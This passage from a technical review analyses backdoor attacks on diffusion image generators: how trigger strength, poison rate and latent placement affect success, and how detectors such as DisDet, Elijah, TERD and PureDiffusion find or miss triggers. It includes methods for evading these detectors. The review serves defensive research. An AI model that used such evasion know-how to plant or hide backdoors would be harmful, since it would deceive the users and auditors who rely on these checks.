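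Chen and colleagues say the model cannot turn fixed pixels into varied outputs, but this does not explain why Mickey Mouse, a single image that needs no variety, was also affected. A more specific explanation is that TrojDiff's sampling formula multiplies the network's noise estimate by γ, so at γ = 0 the network has no direct influence on the pixels inside the patch. If those pixels start pure white, the rest of the formula brings them near zero, which is mid-grey on a scale from −1 to 1.

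This would explain why the horses were unaffected, since a small grey corner looks unremarkable in a photograph but out of place in an image of a digit on a black background. It also fits the size of the error. On a scale from 0 to 1, a grey 3×3 corner in an otherwise perfect copy would produce an MSE of about 0.0022 if the target's own corner is white or black. If so, the noiseless patch failed because of TrojDiff's sampler, and its failure is poor evidence that a trigger can be too visible to work.

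In an appendix, Chen and colleagues also varied the trigger's strength by changing the size of the white patch. A patch of size 1 did much worse than all the others. Larger patches caused no sharp drop, which they attribute to the 10% noise inside them. They again blame the smallest patch's failure on overlap with clean noise. Yet if that patch is one pixel with three colour values, ordinary noise would produce three values as close to 0.9 as the patch's in only about one array in 800. As with the faint Hello Kitty, the problem seems to be more that the signal is hard to learn than that it is absent.

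Chou and colleagues ran a similar test on BadDiffusion, resizing both triggers from 18×18 pixels down to 4×4. Their results for the 14×14 triggers closely match the 5% row of the earlier table, so the poison rate was probably also 5%. The grey box reached an SSIM between 0.89 and 0.94 for all five targets at 18×18, between 0.31 and 0.62 at 14×14, and between 0.03 and 0.41 at 4×4.

Chou and colleagues report that the error with the stop sign stayed stable at every size, but their figures show that the 4×4 sign had the highest error for every target. There was no clear trend from 18×18 down to 8×8, and the 8×8 sign had lower error than the 18×18 one for three of the five targets. A detailed pattern may tolerate shrinking better than a plain box, though it also works less well when very small.

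How strong a trigger must be also depends on how the model is trained. A 14×14 pixel grey box was unreliable with 5% poisoning and 50 epochs of fine-tuning. It became reliable when Chou and colleagues enlarged it, raised the poison rate to 10%, or trained from scratch for 400 epochs. A small or faint trigger that fails in one experiment may therefore have failed for lack of training, so a fair comparison with a stronger trigger must use the same data and number of training steps for both.

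## What gives a trigger away

More training can make a weak trigger work better, but only up to a limit. The network can recognize a trigger only by the difference between triggered noise and ordinary noise. If that difference is too small, no amount of training will let the network separate the two reliably. A defender can look for the same difference to detect the trigger.

### The best possible test

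Suppose a trigger adds a fixed pattern δ to the initial noise without changing its random spread, as BadDiffusion's does. Clean arrays then come from N(0, I) and triggered arrays from N(δ, I). The size of the pattern, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is

KL = ‖δ‖²/2

Only the size of the pattern matters here, so a stop sign and a meaningless speckle of the same size are equally far from clean noise.

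For someone who knows δ, the best test is to multiply each value in the array by the matching value in δ, add up the products and divide by ‖δ‖. Clean noise gives scores that follow a standard bell curve centred on 0, and triggered noise gives the same curve centred on ‖δ‖. If clean and triggered arrays are equally common, the best cut-off is halfway between the two centres, and the average error is

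Φ(−‖δ‖/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. No other test has a lower average error.

For CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues give a distance of 6.21 for a visible trigger and 1.80 for their imperceptible one. If these are values of ‖δ‖, the lowest possible error is about 0.1% for the visible trigger and 18% for the imperceptible one. These error rates are calculated from the formula, not published measurements, and they depend heavily on the pixel scale. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so a distance measured on the common scale from 0 to 1 would double on conversion. The imperceptible trigger's distance would then be 3.60, and its lowest possible error would fall to about 4%.

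The same limit applies to the backdoored model. Only the starting array contains any sign of the trigger, since the noise that the sampler adds later is independent of it. The rule the network learns for choosing between the target and an ordinary image is therefore a test of that array, and it can't be more accurate than the best possible test. If the trigger is faint, the model must sometimes fail to respond to it or sometimes produce the target from clean noise.

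Attackers can tolerate few errors of the second kind. If 1% of clean inputs produced the target, a user who generated 500 images would see it about five times. But a model that keeps this rate at or below 1% must miss at least 70% of triggered inputs at a distance of 1.80, and at least 10% at 3.60.

### Looking for an unknown pattern

A defender usually doesn't know δ, but can still measure an array's total energy, the sum of its squared values. A 32×32 colour array has 3,072 values, so the energy of clean noise averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. A trigger raises this average by ‖δ‖², which is about 39 (0.5 standard deviations) for the visible trigger and about 3 (0.04 standard deviations) for the imperceptible one. Someone who knew the visible trigger could recognise it 99.9% of the time, but its effect on total energy is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

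A trigger is much easier to detect across several inputs, because if every array contains the same pattern, averaging them cancels the noise and leaves the pattern. By the same arithmetic, an average of 10 arrays would reveal the visible trigger at about 5 standard deviations, and an average of 100 would reveal the imperceptible one at about 4. A service that accepts noise from customers could run this check on each customer's submissions, but it would miss an attacker who used the trigger only once.

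TrojDiff's blended triggers are much easier to detect, because blending weakens the noise as well as adding a picture. With noise weight γ, the average squared value of the starting array is at most (1−γ)² + γ², because the picture's pixel values lie between −1 and 1. At the default γ = 0.6 this is 0.52, compared with 1 for clean noise, which puts the sum of squared values at least 18 standard deviations below the mean for clean noise. Even at γ = 0.9 it is about 7 standard deviations below, so overlap with clean noise is unlikely to explain why the attack is weaker at that setting.

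### Checking the noise with a histogram

*DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a practical test of the starting noise. The program sorts the noise values into 50 bins, converts the counts to probabilities, and computes the KL divergence from a histogram of clean noise. Clean noise also scores above zero, because two random samples never have quite the same histogram. On CIFAR-10, its score averaged 0.031 with a standard deviation of 0.012. Sui and colleagues set the threshold three standard deviations above this average, at 0.067, which lets through 99.8% of clean noise samples.

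The test detected every earlier trigger it was tried on. On CIFAR-10, noise with TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger scored 0.183 on average, and noise with BadDiffusion's eyeglasses trigger scored 0.269. On the larger CelebA images, which give a more precise histogram, the threshold was 0.016 and the two triggers scored 0.165 and 0.260, respectively.

A histogram counts values but ignores their positions, so shuffling the whole array would leave the score unchanged. This matters for small patches. Sui and colleagues didn't study these separately because they consider patching a special case of blending and think patches are easier to see. TrojDiff's white corner square covers 3×3 pixels, or 27 of the 3,072 values, which is too few to alter the histogram much. The test would probably miss it, though anyone looking at the array would notice it. A program that checked for small areas with too little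 variation would catch it easily.

Sui and colleagues also trained a trigger to pass their own test. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.025, slightly below the average for clean noise, and 99.9% of the triggered arrays passed. With horses as the target, ASR was 82.0% under the original sampler and 80.1% under DDIM, which is 7 to 8 percentage points below TrojDiff's Hello Kitty with no detector in place. When the target was a single fixed image, ASR was 99.9%, so evading the histogram test reduced it by almost nothing.

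Sui and colleagues report that the learned trigger's values became larger on average as its score fell, so the trigger isn't faint in the sense of the earlier calculation. They suggest that the values come to resemble the distribution of Gaussian noise. The trigger evades one statistic, but defenders have others. Anyone who knows a large fixed pattern can still find it easily, and comparing two triggered inputs would also reveal it, because they would resemble each other, unlike independent noise arrays.

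### Recovering the trigger from the model

Testing the noise requires triggered inputs, which a user who has just downloaded a model doesn't have. The user can instead try to reconstruct the trigger from the model alone, a method called trigger inversion.

Chou and colleagues made an early attempt to find hidden behaviour with Adversarial Neuron Pruning, a defence for image classifiers. They looked for the target rather than the trigger, disturbing the network's weights in the hope that a backdoored model would collapse into producing its target. The method was too unstable to rely on. Doubling the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 could ruin the reconstruction of the target, and in some runs a fairly good reconstruction turned into a black image a step or two later.

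An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, made use of BadDiffusion's training correction, which puts about half of the trigger into the network's noise estimate at the noisiest step. Averaging the estimates over many triggered arrays cancels the random part and leaves half the trigger. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern τ that minimises

‖ average of ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − 0.5·τ ‖

It starts from random values and adjusts τ step by step. This needs no images and no knowledge of the target.

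The search returns some pattern for every model, including clean ones, so An and colleagues add a second check. They generate 16 images from noise containing τ, then measure how much the images differ from one another and how much neighboring pixels differ within each image. A backdoored model tends to produce smooth, near-identical images because they are all copies of the target. A clean model tends to produce varied, poor images because it has never learned to handle shifted noise.

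An and colleagues tested the Elijah detector on 151 clean models and 296 models backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. When they calibrated it on models backdoored with a different attack from the one being tested, accuracy was 100% for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion and 98% for TrojDiff. When they calibrated it on clean models only, with the false-alarm rate set to 5%, accuracy ranged from 92% to 100%.

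The reconstructed trigger usually wasn't an exact copy of the real one, but it still activated the backdoor. The network evidently responds to a range of patterns similar to the attacker's trigger, which makes the defender's search easier.

Elijah can also remove the backdoor by retraining the network to give the same output with the trigger as without it. This cut ASR by 99% on average, while FID rose by 3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a tenth of the clean training data left ASR close to 100%, so users can't rely on it to remove a backdoor.

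An attacker who knows about Elijah could try to suppress the shift it looks for. An and colleagues tried penalising the shift at the noisiest step and, separately, training it only from the next step onwards. Neither attempt produced a working backdoor. This is good evidence that attacks of this type depend on the shift at the start of sampling, but weaker evidence about attackers in general, because Elijah's designers chose both attempts.

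### Cancelling the unknown correction

*TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes Elijah's fixed factor of 0.5 as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff, whose network learns to output the plain noise. The criticism is correct for TrojDiff. But for BadDiffusion, the factor at the noisiest step is about 0.502 with the standard noise schedule, so Elijah's value is almost exactly right.

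TERD avoids having to know the factor. It adds a candidate trigger r to two different noise arrays, ε₁ and ε₂, and looks at the part of the network's output that the noise doesn't account for. If r is the real trigger, this leftover part should be the same for both arrays, whatever multiple of the trigger it contains. Subtracting one from the other cancels it. In simplified form, TERD minimises

‖ [ε_θ(x_t(ε₁, r), t) − ε₁] − [ε_θ(x_t(ε₂, r), t) − ε₂] ‖ − λ·‖r‖

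The last term rewards larger patterns and keeps the search from settling on an empty trigger.

Building x_t requires a target image, which the defender doesn't have. Almost nothing of the target remains at the noisiest steps, so TERD starts there, using random noise in place of the target to estimate the trigger. It then runs a fast sampler with that trigger and uses the resulting picture as an estimate of the target to refine the trigger.

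Mo and colleagues judge a model by computing the KL divergence between clean noise and noise that contains the reconstructed trigger. Unlike Elijah's check, this doesn't require the generated images to look alike, so it can also work when the attacker's target is a whole class. They can also use the reconstructed trigger to screen inputs, which removes much of the handicap described earlier, because a defender with a good reconstruction can look for that specific pattern. Mo and colleagues report that TERD flagged every backdoored case and cleared every clean one on data of several resolutions.

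### Where these methods fail

Elijah and TERD do much worse in the tests Truong and Le ran to evaluate their own defence, PureDiffusion (*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, 2025). PureDiffusion extends Elijah's idea from the noisiest step to the first 50 denoising steps, which requires knowing how much of the trigger the network removes at each step. For BadDiffusion, the formula Truong and Le derive for this amount simplifies to exactly the correction the attacker uses in training.

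If the defender doesn't know the noise schedule, PureDiffusion plants a backdoor with a trigger of the defender's choosing in a copy of the suspect model and measures the amounts directly. They hardly depend on which trigger the defender uses. Truong and Le say this option suits defenders without access to the model's parameters, but it is hard to see how such a defender could copy and retrain the model.

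After this search, PureDiffusion refines the result by comparing pairs of noise arrays, much as TERD does. It flags a model if the reconstructed trigger is statistically unusual, or if images generated with the trigger differ from one another at most one-fifth as much as images generated without it.

Truong and Le used 200 backdoored and 100 clean models. Their default triggers were the boxes and small stop sign from earlier papers, and their difficult triggers included warning signs and a larger stop sign. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

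| Attack | Elijah, default / difficult | TERD, default / difficult | PureDiffusion, default / difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 89% / 25% | 96% / 12% | 100% / 93% |
| TrojDiff | 43% / 16% | 93% / 65% | 100% / 98% |
| VillanDiffusion | 12% / 8% | 89% / 6% | 100% / 76% |

The difficult triggers named here are all plain pictures that anyone could recognise. A trigger that is obvious to a person can therefore be hard to reconstruct from a model, which is evidence against the common assumption that explicit triggers are the easy ones to detect.

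The target also affects how well a trigger can be reconstructed. TERD's reconstruction of one of the warning signs activated the backdoor 97% of the time when the target was a cat, but never when it was a hat. With the large stop sign and the hat, the reconstructions from both Elijah and TERD failed completely, while PureDiffusion's worked 69% of the time. Truong and Le also found that, with the small stop sign and the hat, Elijah and TERD struggled at poison rates of around 10%, whereas An and colleagues had reported successful detection at every rate from 5% to 90%.

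Hard triggers can't explain all of the disagreement. Elijah detected every VillanDiffusion model in its designers' tests, but in the new tests it detected only 12% of those with default triggers and wrongly flagged 40% of the clean models in that comparison. Truong and Le say they kept the original settings, but flagging clean models so much more often than backdoored ones suggests that Elijah's thresholds didn't carry over to the new collection of models. TERD looks more reliable on the default triggers, so its sharp drop on the difficult ones is more convincing evidence of a real weakness.

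In the experiment most relevant to stealth, Truong and Le restricted the size of the triggers so that triggered noise resembled clean noise. PureDiffusion's statistical check of the reconstructed trigger detected only 24% of these backdoors, while its check for near-identical images detected 97%. A test of the noise can miss a faint trigger, but a backdoor that always produces the same picture is easy to recognise once the defender finds a pattern that activates it.

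Attackers can weaken the image check by using several targets. With three targets, the image check detected 52% of the backdoored models, while the statistical check detected 97%. Using both therefore makes sense. Truong and Le report that the two checks together detected 97% to 98% of backdoored models in both experiments.

However, the reported false-alarm rates are inconsistent. If either check is enough to flag a model, using both cannot reduce false alarms. Yet in the faint-trigger experiment, the combined method cleared 99.2% of clean models, while the statistical check alone cleared 92.9%. The combined figures must come from different thresholds or different models, so it isn't clear how often PureDiffusion would reject a clean model.

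### Signs during generation

A defender can also watch denoising while the model makes an image. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares the network's noise estimates at neighbouring steps. In ordinary runs, the estimate changes in a fairly regular way. When a trigger pulls the image towards the attacker's target, the change at some steps is unusually large.

The detector computes the mean squared difference between consecutive noise estimates. It learns the normal average and spread at each step from 500 clean prompts, and flags a run if any monitored step exceeds its average by more than a set margin. The margin ranges from 2.5 to 6 standard deviations and is smaller at the early, noisier steps, where normal runs vary most. An outside auditor needs only a log of the noise estimates, so a company can have its service checked without sharing the model's weights.

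Wang and colleagues tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion, with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector's accuracy averaged 86%, compared with 75% for the next-best method. It reached 91% to 96% on attacks that inserted a patch or replaced the whole image, but only 74% to 75% on two that replaced one kind of object with another.

They also tried to defeat the detector. Training the backdoored model to keep neighbouring estimates similar made detection harder, but it badly damaged the images, with or without the trigger. They then tried confining the backdoor to the later, less noisy steps that the detector ignores. That attack failed completely, while backdoors trained on the noisier steps worked every time. An and colleagues likewise tried and failed to hide the shift from Elijah. The backdoor seems to steer the image to the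 attacker's target early in generation, so the attacker has little freedom to move the evidence elsewhere.

All five attacks used text triggers, so the results may not extend to image triggers in the initial noise. BadDiffusion's correction changes smoothly from one step to the next, so a detector that relies on sudden changes might have a weaker signal.

### Clipping the image at every step

Chou and colleagues found by accident that a small change to the sampler can disrupt BadDiffusion without detecting anything. At each step, the sampler can use the network's noise estimate to calculate the finished image it implies:

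x̃_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

Inference-time clipping limits every value of this implied image to the normal pixel range, −1 to 1, before the sampler takes the next step.

Chou and colleagues suggest that clipping weakens the trigger and returns sampling to the clean process, though they leave the exact mechanism to future work. The formulas support this. At the noisiest step, a BadDiffusion network's noise prediction includes about half of the trigger, so the other half stays in the implied image. Dividing by √ᾱ_T, which is about 0.006, then magnifies that half to nearly 80 times the trigger's original strength. Clipping removes almost all of this, and sampling no longer follows the process the attacker trained.

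In models with the grey box trigger, clipping reduced the backdoor's effect without eliminating it. At poison rates from 20% to 70%, the MSE for the hat target was below 0.00002 without clipping and about 0.1 with it. A clean model's MSE against the hat is 0.241, so the clipped outputs were still much closer to the target. For the small corner pattern at a 70% poison rate, SSIM with the target was still 0.59 with clipping. Clipping changed the FID of normal images by less than 0.7.

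Chou and colleagues warn that a more advanced attack would probably get around this defence. It also doesn't protect against TrojDiff, because the attacker runs a special sampler and can leave out the clipping. Clipping requires knowing the normal range of the values. Pixels have one by definition, but the compressed latents of a latent diffusion model don't, so a defender would first have to work one out.

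## Triggers in compressed latents and internal features

Most of the triggers measured so far were patterns in the initial noise of models that work directly on pixels. In a latent diffusion model, the denoising network receives only compressed latents, so any trigger has to act through an array that people don't normally look at. If the usual claim is right, latent triggers should be harder to find but work less well. The published evidence is mixed on both points, and much of it comes from experiments that changed several variables at once.

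### The same pictures in a latent diffusion model

In the closest published test of trigger location, Chou and colleagues used their VillanDiffusion framework to attack two models that generate CelebA-HQ faces, with eyeglasses and a stop sign as triggers. One model works on pixels and the other on compressed latents of 64×64 positions.

In their formulas, r is a photograph stamped with the trigger, and it is mixed into the noisy training arrays. In a latent diffusion model those arrays have the latent's size, so r must first be reduced to that size. The obvious way is to pass it through the encoder, although the formulas contain no encoding step. If so, the network learns to go from noise centred on the encoded r to the encoded target, which the decoder then turns into the cat or the hat. The attacker chooses an ordinary picture as the trigger, but the network receives only a compressed version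 of it.

The table shows the MSE between triggered outputs and the target; a value near zero means the backdoor works. It covers the four samplers that Chou and colleagues ran on both models: UniPC, DEIS, and the second-order versions of DPM-Solver and DPM-Solver++.

| Poison rate | Glasses to cat, pixel model | Glasses to cat, latent model | Stop sign to hat, pixel model | Stop sign to hat, latent model |
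|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.252 | 0.251 |
| 20% | 0.003 | not tested | 0.001 (UniPC: 0.244) | not tested |
| 30% | 0.001 | 0.384 | 0.001 | 0.251 |
| 50% | 0.001–0.004 | 0.383 | 0.001 | 0.251 |
| 70% | 0.0004 | 0.371–0.372 | 0.0002 | 0.001–0.007 |
| 90% | not tested | 0.0003–0.011 | not tested | 0.0002–0.010 |

In the pixel model, both triggers work with all four samplers at 30%. In the latent model, neither has any real effect at 50%. The stop sign works from 70% and the glasses only at 90%. The error drops slightly for the glasses at 70%, but this doesn't mean a few outputs were copies of the cat. If 3% of them had been, the average SSIM would have risen by about 0.03, but it rose by little more than 0.001 at most.

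When the latent backdoor works, SSIM with the target is between 0.93 and 0.99, while the pixel model never exceeds 0.89 with the same four samplers. The latent attack's weakness is therefore the amount of poisoning it needs. An attacker who controls the whole training process, as Chou and colleagues assume, can use a 90% poison rate if the model still generates normal images well. With the glasses it did, since FID rose by at most 7.2%. With the stop sign at a 70% poison rate, FID rose by 4% to 35%, depending on the sampler. But it also rose by up to 33% at a 30% poison rate, where the trigger had no effect, so a working backdoor can't be the only cause of the damage.

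These results support the first half of the claim, that latent-space triggers are less effective, but they don't show that the trigger's location is the cause. The two models started from different networks, and Chou and colleagues trained them with different learning rates and for different numbers of epochs (2,000 for the latent model and 1,500 for the pixel model). They repeated most of their experiments three times but lacked the resources to repeat these.

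The samplers also provide less independent confirmation than they seem to. In the pixel model, several of them have the same FID and MSE to three digits, which different algorithms would be unlikely to produce. The pixel model also failed with the stop sign at both 30% and 50% under third-order DPM-Solver, a sampler that Chou and colleagues didn't report for the latent model.

### A trigger learned in Stable Diffusion's latent

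InvLBA, an attack by Xiang and colleagues, targets an image classifier rather than Stable Diffusion. The classifier's owner has too few photographs and adds generated images to the training set. The attacker supplies some of these images with the trigger in them. Their labels are correct, so a person checking the data wouldn't find a dog labelled as a cat, but the classifier still learns to associate the trigger with one class.

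Xiang and colleagues find the trigger with a separate classifier that stands in for the victim's. They adjust a perturbation to the latent until the stand-in assigns the resulting images to the attacker's class, and they limit how far any latent value can move. They poison 20% of the images in that class, which is 2% of all training images in a dataset with ten equal classes.

InvLBA was compared with six earlier attacks whose triggers are in pixels, including Narcissus and COMBAT, which learn faint patterns, and BadNets, which uses a small patch. The table gives the highest ASR that any of the six achieved on each dataset, with or without generated images in the training set.

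| Dataset | Best pixel-level trigger | InvLBA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-S | 12.5% | 98.3% |
| ImageNet-10-S | 40.9% | 72.4% |
| CelebA-S | 75.2% | 97.6% |
| Caltech-101 | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Cars | 21.4% | 39.9% |
| Pets | 32.4% | 69.1% |

The latent trigger is the most effective on every dataset, which is evidence against the claim that latent-space triggers are less effective. Its average ASR is 71.7%. The published gain of 46.43% is the difference in percentage points between this average and that of Narcissus, which was 25.3% on classifiers trained without generated images. On classifiers trained with generated images, Narcissus averaged 18.4%, so the gap under the same conditions is larger, at 53 points. The latent trigger also works when the victim's classifier has a different design from the stand-in, with an ASR between 50% and 98% in nine such tests. It hardly affects accuracy on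 normal images.

To measure visibility, Xiang and colleagues asked 20 people to pick the poisoned image from groups of five. They used 200 groups from each of three datasets and told the participants beforehand what triggers typically look like. The participants chose wrongly 80.2% of the time on average, almost exactly the 80% expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that the poisoned images look normal, but it doesn't show that the latent and pixel triggers were equally visible. Xiang and colleagues tuned the pixel triggers to be invisible, but the user study included only their own triggers. Narcissus can also change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, whereas InvLBA limits how much the latent changes, and the remaining denoising steps then produce a new picture. That picture could differ from the clean version by far more than 8 levels and still look natural, and participants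 never saw the two versions side by side. InvLBA may therefore work better partly because it can make larger changes to the pixels.

The result may also not apply to a denoising network, because the classifier receives only finished pictures and learns from the trigger's effect on pixels. The pixel-level attacks were unusually weak here. On CIFAR-10-S, which has 100 photographs in each of ten classes, the best scored only slightly above the 10% expected from random guessing.

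### Changing the model's representation of a picture

BadRSSD combines a patch in the picture with training on PCA-compressed data. It targets diffusion models that learn image representations as well as generate images. These models cut a picture into square blocks, typically 16×16 pixels, and use PCA to reduce the 768 colour values in each block to 48 numbers. They add noise to these numbers, turn them back into a noisy picture, and pass it through an encoder, a denoising network and a decoder.

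The training objective has three parts. The first matches the PCA representation of a poisoned image to that of the target, the second makes the final output resemble the target, and the third spreads out the network's activations for different images. Strictly speaking, only the third acts on internal features, because the model calculates the PCA representation before the denoising network runs.

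At a 5% poison rate, *BadRSSD* reports an ASR between 87% and 95% on five dataset combinations, and better scores than BadDiffusion and TrojDiff on each. For example, with pretraining on ImageNet and further training on CelebA-HQ, FID is 38.5 for BadRSSD, 47.3 for BadDiffusion and 50.1 for TrojDiff. The MSE between triggered outputs and the target is 0.121, 0.173 and 0.194 respectively. Raising the poison rate from 0% to 50% increases FID on CelebA-HQ from 37.9 to 41.5, so the quality of normal images falls only slightly.

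The success rates are difficult to interpret because an output counts as the target when its SSIM exceeds a threshold that the paper doesn't give. The threshold is probably lenient. On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate, the paper describes the copies as only partial, yet ASR is 87% to 91%. In another experiment, removing the PCA part of the objective raised MSE to 0.383, but ASR was still 62%. In Chou and colleagues' tests on CelebA-HQ, a clean model had about the same error against the cat target, although the two studies used different targets.

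The results against defences are more striking. The table compares BadRSSD with BadDiffusion on the share of cases each defence detected and the ASR that remained afterwards. The ranges cover poison rates from 5% to 50% for Elijah and two settings for TERD.

| Defence | Detected, BadDiffusion | Detected, BadRSSD | Remaining ASR, BadDiffusion | Remaining ASR, BadRSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisDet, at 1% false alarms | 87% | 9% | 8% | 93% |
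| Elijah | 82–100% | 5–18% | 4–6% | 94–99% |
| TERD | 77–85% | 4–7% | 8% | 92% |

Taken at face value, BadRSSD is both more effective and harder to detect than an attack with an ordinary trigger in the noise, so there would be no trade-off at all. But a detail of the attack offers a different explanation. To align a poisoned picture with the target, BadRSSD takes the picture's PCA numbers, z_P, and adds the difference between them and the target's numbers, z_T:

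z_P + (z_T − z_P) = z_T

The result matches the target's values exactly and retains nothing of the picture or the trigger. According to the supplement to *BadRSSD*, triggered inputs also pass through this alignment at full strength during inference. The supplement also gives a noise schedule that never exceeds 0.1, so the network would receive a nearly intact version of the target and only have to remove the noise. A normal denoising network might do much the same. Applying the same alignment to a clean model would show how much the backdoor training contributes.

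If inference works this way, the attacker must modify the program that runs the model, and that program must include a way to select which inputs to align. This would also explain why defences that search the network for a trigger fail. The network might not need to respond to the corner patch, because the alignment step has already replaced the picture.

The supplement's descriptions of the defences also differ from the published methods. It describes Elijah as searching for a pattern that produces a known target and then removing the responsible neurons, but the published Elijah does neither. It also leaves out TERD's comparison between two noise arrays. Some adaptation was probably necessary, since BadRSSD's network predicts a clean latent instead of noise. Even so, the low detection rates may apply only to these adapted versions, not to the defences that An, Mo and their colleagues tested.

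### Why latent triggers might be weaker

*Data-Chain Backdoor* reported that an encoder can weaken a pixel trigger by discarding fine detail. This could matter for a faint speckle, but an encoder should mostly preserve a large, coarse pattern such as a stop sign or a pair of glasses. Lost detail therefore probably doesn't explain why the latent model needed 70% to 90% poisoning. The encoder also changes the scale of the values, so a strong pattern in pixels could become a weak one in the latent, or the reverse. To isolate the encoder's effect, a researcher could measure the size of the encoded trigger, then train on triggers of that size placed directly in the latent. None of the studies discussed here did this, so distortion by the encoder remains only a possible explanation for Chou and colleagues' results.

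The decoder can't explain them either, because it runs after the denoising network has turned the triggered noise into the target or something else. It can blur the resulting image but can't change whether the network responds to the trigger. The decoder does matter for InvLBA, because the classifier receives only decoded images. Enough of the trigger survived decoding to give an average ASR of 72%.

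Noise alone can't explain why the glasses and the stop sign failed as triggers in the latent model, because they worked in the pixel model, which starts from noise of the same strength. Whether noise masks a trigger depends on the size of the trigger's encoded pattern relative to the noise, which Chou and colleagues didn't report.

Xiang and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of noise on a latent-designed trigger. They cleaned the poisoned training images with DataElixir, a defence that uses a diffusion model to remove triggers. Cleaning weakened the trigger but did not remove it, with ASR falling from 98% to 78% on CIFAR-10-S, from 72% to 51% on ImageNet-10-S, and from 98% to 82% on CelebA-S. They didn't report the same test for pixel-level triggers, so it is unclear which kind survives cleaning better.

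A compressed latent also has fewer values than the image, which may leave less room for a trigger. This can't be the whole explanation, because backdoors work on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of about 10%, and CIFAR-10 images have only 32×32 positions, a quarter as many as the 64×64 latent.

Size could still matter for faint triggers. If each value can change by at most a and there are d values, the largest possible total size of the pattern is

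‖δ‖ = a·√d

Suppose a is 0.02. A 256×256 colour picture has 196,608 values, so the total can reach 8.9. A 64×64 latent with three values at each position has 12,288, so the total can reach only 2.2. By the formula for the best possible test, the lowest average error in telling triggered from clean noise would be about 1 in 200,000 for the picture and 13% for the latent. These error rates are calculated, not measured, and they assume the same limit for both arrays. An attacker who doesn't care what the latent looks like doesn't need that limit. The calculation also does little to explain why the glasses and the stop sign failed, because they weren't faint.

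The need for access to the generation program is a real obstacle for attackers, but it can't lower a published ASR, because researchers already have that access and insert the trigger themselves before they count successes. The obstacle also isn't specific to compressed latents, since Aiken and colleagues raise it against triggers in the initial noise generally. An attacker using InvLBA needs less access to the victim's software, because they can make the poisoned images on their own computer and presumably prepare triggered test images the same way.

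Too little training is another possible reason, since longer training made a low poison rate work on CIFAR-10. Chou and colleagues expect longer training to improve the normal images from the latent model attacked with the stop sign, but they didn't test whether it would also lower the poison rate the attack needs. The attack failed completely at one rate and produced near-perfect copies at the next, which is at least consistent with a backdoor that hadn't yet formed at the lower rate.

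### Why latent triggers might be harder to find

A change to a compressed latent can spread across the decoded image instead of forming a visible patch. Each latent position affects a region of pixels, and any later denoising steps can adjust the rest of the image to fit. Xiang and colleagues suggest that these later steps make their trigger less visible. Their user study confirms that people can't see the trigger, but it doesn't show why. Testing their explanation would require inserting the same trigger at different steps and repeating the study for each one.

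The explanation doesn't fit BadRSSD. The paper calls its trigger non-local, but the attacker adds it to one corner of the image as a 16×16-pixel patch, which covers 1/256 of a 256×256 image. A patch this small could evade DisDet's histogram test wherever the model processes it. But the paper says it used consistent triggers for all the attacks, and DisDet detected BadDiffusion easily, so the inputs DisDet examined probably differed in some other way, perhaps because of the alignment step.

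Another proposed reason is that a latent-space trigger leaves no fixed pixel pattern for a defender to reconstruct. This is true of InvLBA in the sense that it changes the latent the same way each time, but the effect on the pixels depends on the picture. Xiang and colleagues found that their classifiers passed Neural Cleanse, a defence that looks for an unusually small pattern capable of switching a classifier's answer to one class. However, a change spread over the whole picture might pass this test even if its pixel pattern were fixed. Xiang and colleagues didn't report Neural Cleanse results for any pixel-level trigger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a variable pattern from that of a widespread one.

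*BadRSSD* similarly attributes the failure of Elijah and TERD to searching in the wrong space. But it also reports the distance between the real trigger and TERD's reconstruction, about 0.8 for BadRSSD and 0.2 for BadDiffusion. Measuring that distance requires a fixed real trigger, so in this case there was a pixel pattern to find. The paper also credits the part of the objective that spreads out the network's activations with making the attack stealthier. Removing that part raised ASR slightly, from 94.7% to 95.2%, and worsened FID from 38.5 to 49.5. This shows that it protects normal images, but the paper doesn't report how removing it affects detection.

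A trigger with no fixed form in pixels can still have one elsewhere, such as in the latent. The triggers Chou and colleagues used in the latent diffusion model shift the network's input by a pattern, just as they do in a pixel model. A defender who has the model can therefore run the same kind of search for the pattern on arrays of the latent's size, which have fewer values to recover. A search confined to pixels could miss such a trigger, but that would be a limitation of the search.

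Altering a model's representations can also leave signs that are detectable without finding the trigger. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* reports that poisoning the encoder of a text-to-image model distorts how the encoder represents meanings even when no trigger is present, and traces this to a change that centres on the attacker's target and also affects related concepts. The finding concerns encoders, not denoising networks, but it gives reason to doubt that manipulating a model internally is always stealthier, since a model can produce normal-looking images and still represent some concepts in a measurably different way.

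## Whether an imperceptible trigger can work as well as a visible one

An attacker can keep a trigger in the noise or the pixels, rather than a latent space, and hide it by making it too faint to see. In TrojDiff's experiments, cutting the Hello Kitty trigger to a quarter of its usual strength lowered ASR by 7 to 8 percentage points. TrojDiff starts with a chosen picture and weakens it, whereas three later attacks use a program to search for a faint pattern that works well. Their reported results match or beat those of visible triggers. If those results hold, attackers don't have to choose between effectiveness and stealth.

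### Learning the trigger and the model together

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* describes a search that alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the trigger to move the current model's output towards the target. The second trains the model on ordinary images and on the current trigger. A fixed limit on how much any value can change keeps the trigger faint.

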